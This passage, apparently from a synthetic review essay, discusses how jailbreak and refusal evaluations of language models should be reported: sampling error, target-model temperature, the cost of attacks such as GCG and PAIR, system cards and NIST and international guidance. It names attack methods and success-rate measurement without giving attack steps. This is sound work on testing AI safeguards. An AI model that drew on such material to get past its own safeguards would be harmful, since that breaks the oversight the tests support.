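Suppose that out of 100 requests, 10 always succeed, 20 succeed half the time and 70 never do. With one reply per request, the standard error is 4.0 points. Tripling the number of replies per request lowers it only to 3.6, while tripling the number of requests lowers it to 2.3. For estimating how a model handles harmful requests in general, adding new requests is therefore more useful than collecting more replies to the same ones, if the benchmark has unused requests.

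When a replication uses the same requests, the first term drops out because both teams have the same mix of easy and hard ones. Each team's sampling error is then 2.2 points with one reply per request and 1.3 with three, so Larsen's extra replies are useful for finding out why two runs disagree.

### The target model's temperature

Monteuuis and colleagues disagree with most of this literature about whether papers need to report the target model's temperature, and their own position is somewhat inconsistent. In their methods section, they say that ASR is sensitive to temperature and criticise papers for leaving it out. In their results section, they say that it "need not be reported". In their summary, they call reporting it good practice but leave it off the minimum checklist.

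The argument for leaving out the target model's temperature rests on one experiment, which replayed finished attack prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1. The change in temperature moved the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and never changed how the attacks ranked by ASR. Leaving the temperature out may therefore do no harm if a reader only wants to know which of those attacks is strongest.

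This result is a poor basis for a general rule. An 18-point change is as large as the gap between the two invented teams, who would want to know about it. The experiment was also small. With about 50 independent runs per score, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of up to about ±20 points, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. A shift in the same direction across all the attacks and models would have been easier to see, so its absence is some evidence against a large general effect.

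Reporting the temperature matters more for best-of-K scores, because without it a reader can't tell how varied the K replies were. It takes only a few characters, so it is well worth including even if it often turns out not to matter. The International Network tells evaluators to document and justify their sampling settings.

The disagreement may matter in practice, because Monteuuis and colleagues say their methods will support MLCommons' security benchmarks, and a checklist built into a benchmark would probably have more influence than one in a paper.

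### Cost, small studies and existence proofs

Cost is the most serious objection to longer reports. Besides the 256,000 forward passes for GCG, Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR, a comparatively efficient attack, can need 60,000 passes for one request before any judging. Requiring large benchmarks, several seeds and thousands of human labels would exclude many university groups. The International Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize, and whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice.

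Repeated attacks and human labels are expensive, but saving settings, token IDs and replies costs little and lets others do the expensive work later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because reanalysing logged data wasn't enough. If a group can make only one improvement, it should probably be to save everything.

Some saved replies will contain the harmful material the test checks for. Evaluators can publish the settings, labels and request numbers, and share the replies only with other researchers.

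Small, quick studies also let researchers try an idea before committing to it. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which 100 carefully chosen questions closely predicted scores on the full MMLU, which has more than 15,000 questions. But MMLU measures knowledge, so this finding is only weak evidence that 100 requests can predict the result of a new attack.

They counter that small studies shift work onto others. If every paper picks its own 50 requests, anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun all the earlier methods. They propose that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They acknowledge that reviewers may start to accept results from the small subset as sufficient.

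Beyer and colleagues also object that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved quickly while researchers were criticising the standard metrics for disagreeing with human perception. This is a fair reply to the claim that noisy scores stop all progress, but it is less useful to a company that is choosing between two models and needs those particular scores to be right.

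Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that aim only to show that a failure exists. One harmful reply that a person has checked proves that the model can produce it, and an error rate or confidence interval wouldn't strengthen that proof. The tester still needs to save the prompt, the settings and the reply so that the developer can reproduce the failure. The exemption doesn't apply once the tester turns the finding into a percentage and compares it with someone else's. It also doesn't cover a claim that the model has no such failure, because failing to find a harmful reply doesn't show that none exists.

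### What two system cards disclose

Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI disclose different parts of the information needed to reproduce a score. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 states whether each result used a system prompt, gives margins of error, reports refusals of harmless requests and describes how strict the grading was.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 explains how the company chose its conversations, what its main metric counts and how far readers can generalize from the error rates.

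These disclosures help readers interpret the scores, but rerunning the tests would also require the requests themselves, the decoding settings, the token limit, and the judge's exact version and instructions. Outsiders may not have the requests even when a developer describes its method well. Beyer and colleagues note that leading laboratories have large internal test sets and use public ones mainly so that others can compare results.

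Outside researchers may need the developer's permission, as well as its settings, to reproduce a score on a hosted model. Monteuuis and colleagues left commercial models out of their jailbreak tests because such testing would probably breach the providers' terms of service.

### Official guidance

Official bodies have begun to publish guidance on reporting, but mostly for tests of what models can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices are voluntary, and one of its three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, describes statistical models for measuring uncertainty in benchmark scores. Its examples use three capability benchmarks and 22 models, and include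 no refusal tests.

The guide from the International Network, which includes institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and six other countries, followed in July. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the network's first guide on best practice. The guide tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the code version, the inference settings, the prompt templates and the scoring set-up, and to keep the logs of both the tested model and the judge. It also tells them to state whether safeguards were on and to check the judge against human labels.

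That list covers most of the invented record, but the guide explicitly excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, such as refusal testing. An evaluator can still use the list for a jailbreak study, though the guide includes little about matching the number of attempts between attacks or measuring a judge's errors separately for each attack.

The guide also cites a firmer requirement in an appendix to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as well as validity inside and outside the test.

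NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the newest American draft, doesn't fill the gap either. NIST published it on 24 November and invites comments until 22 February on how to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task.
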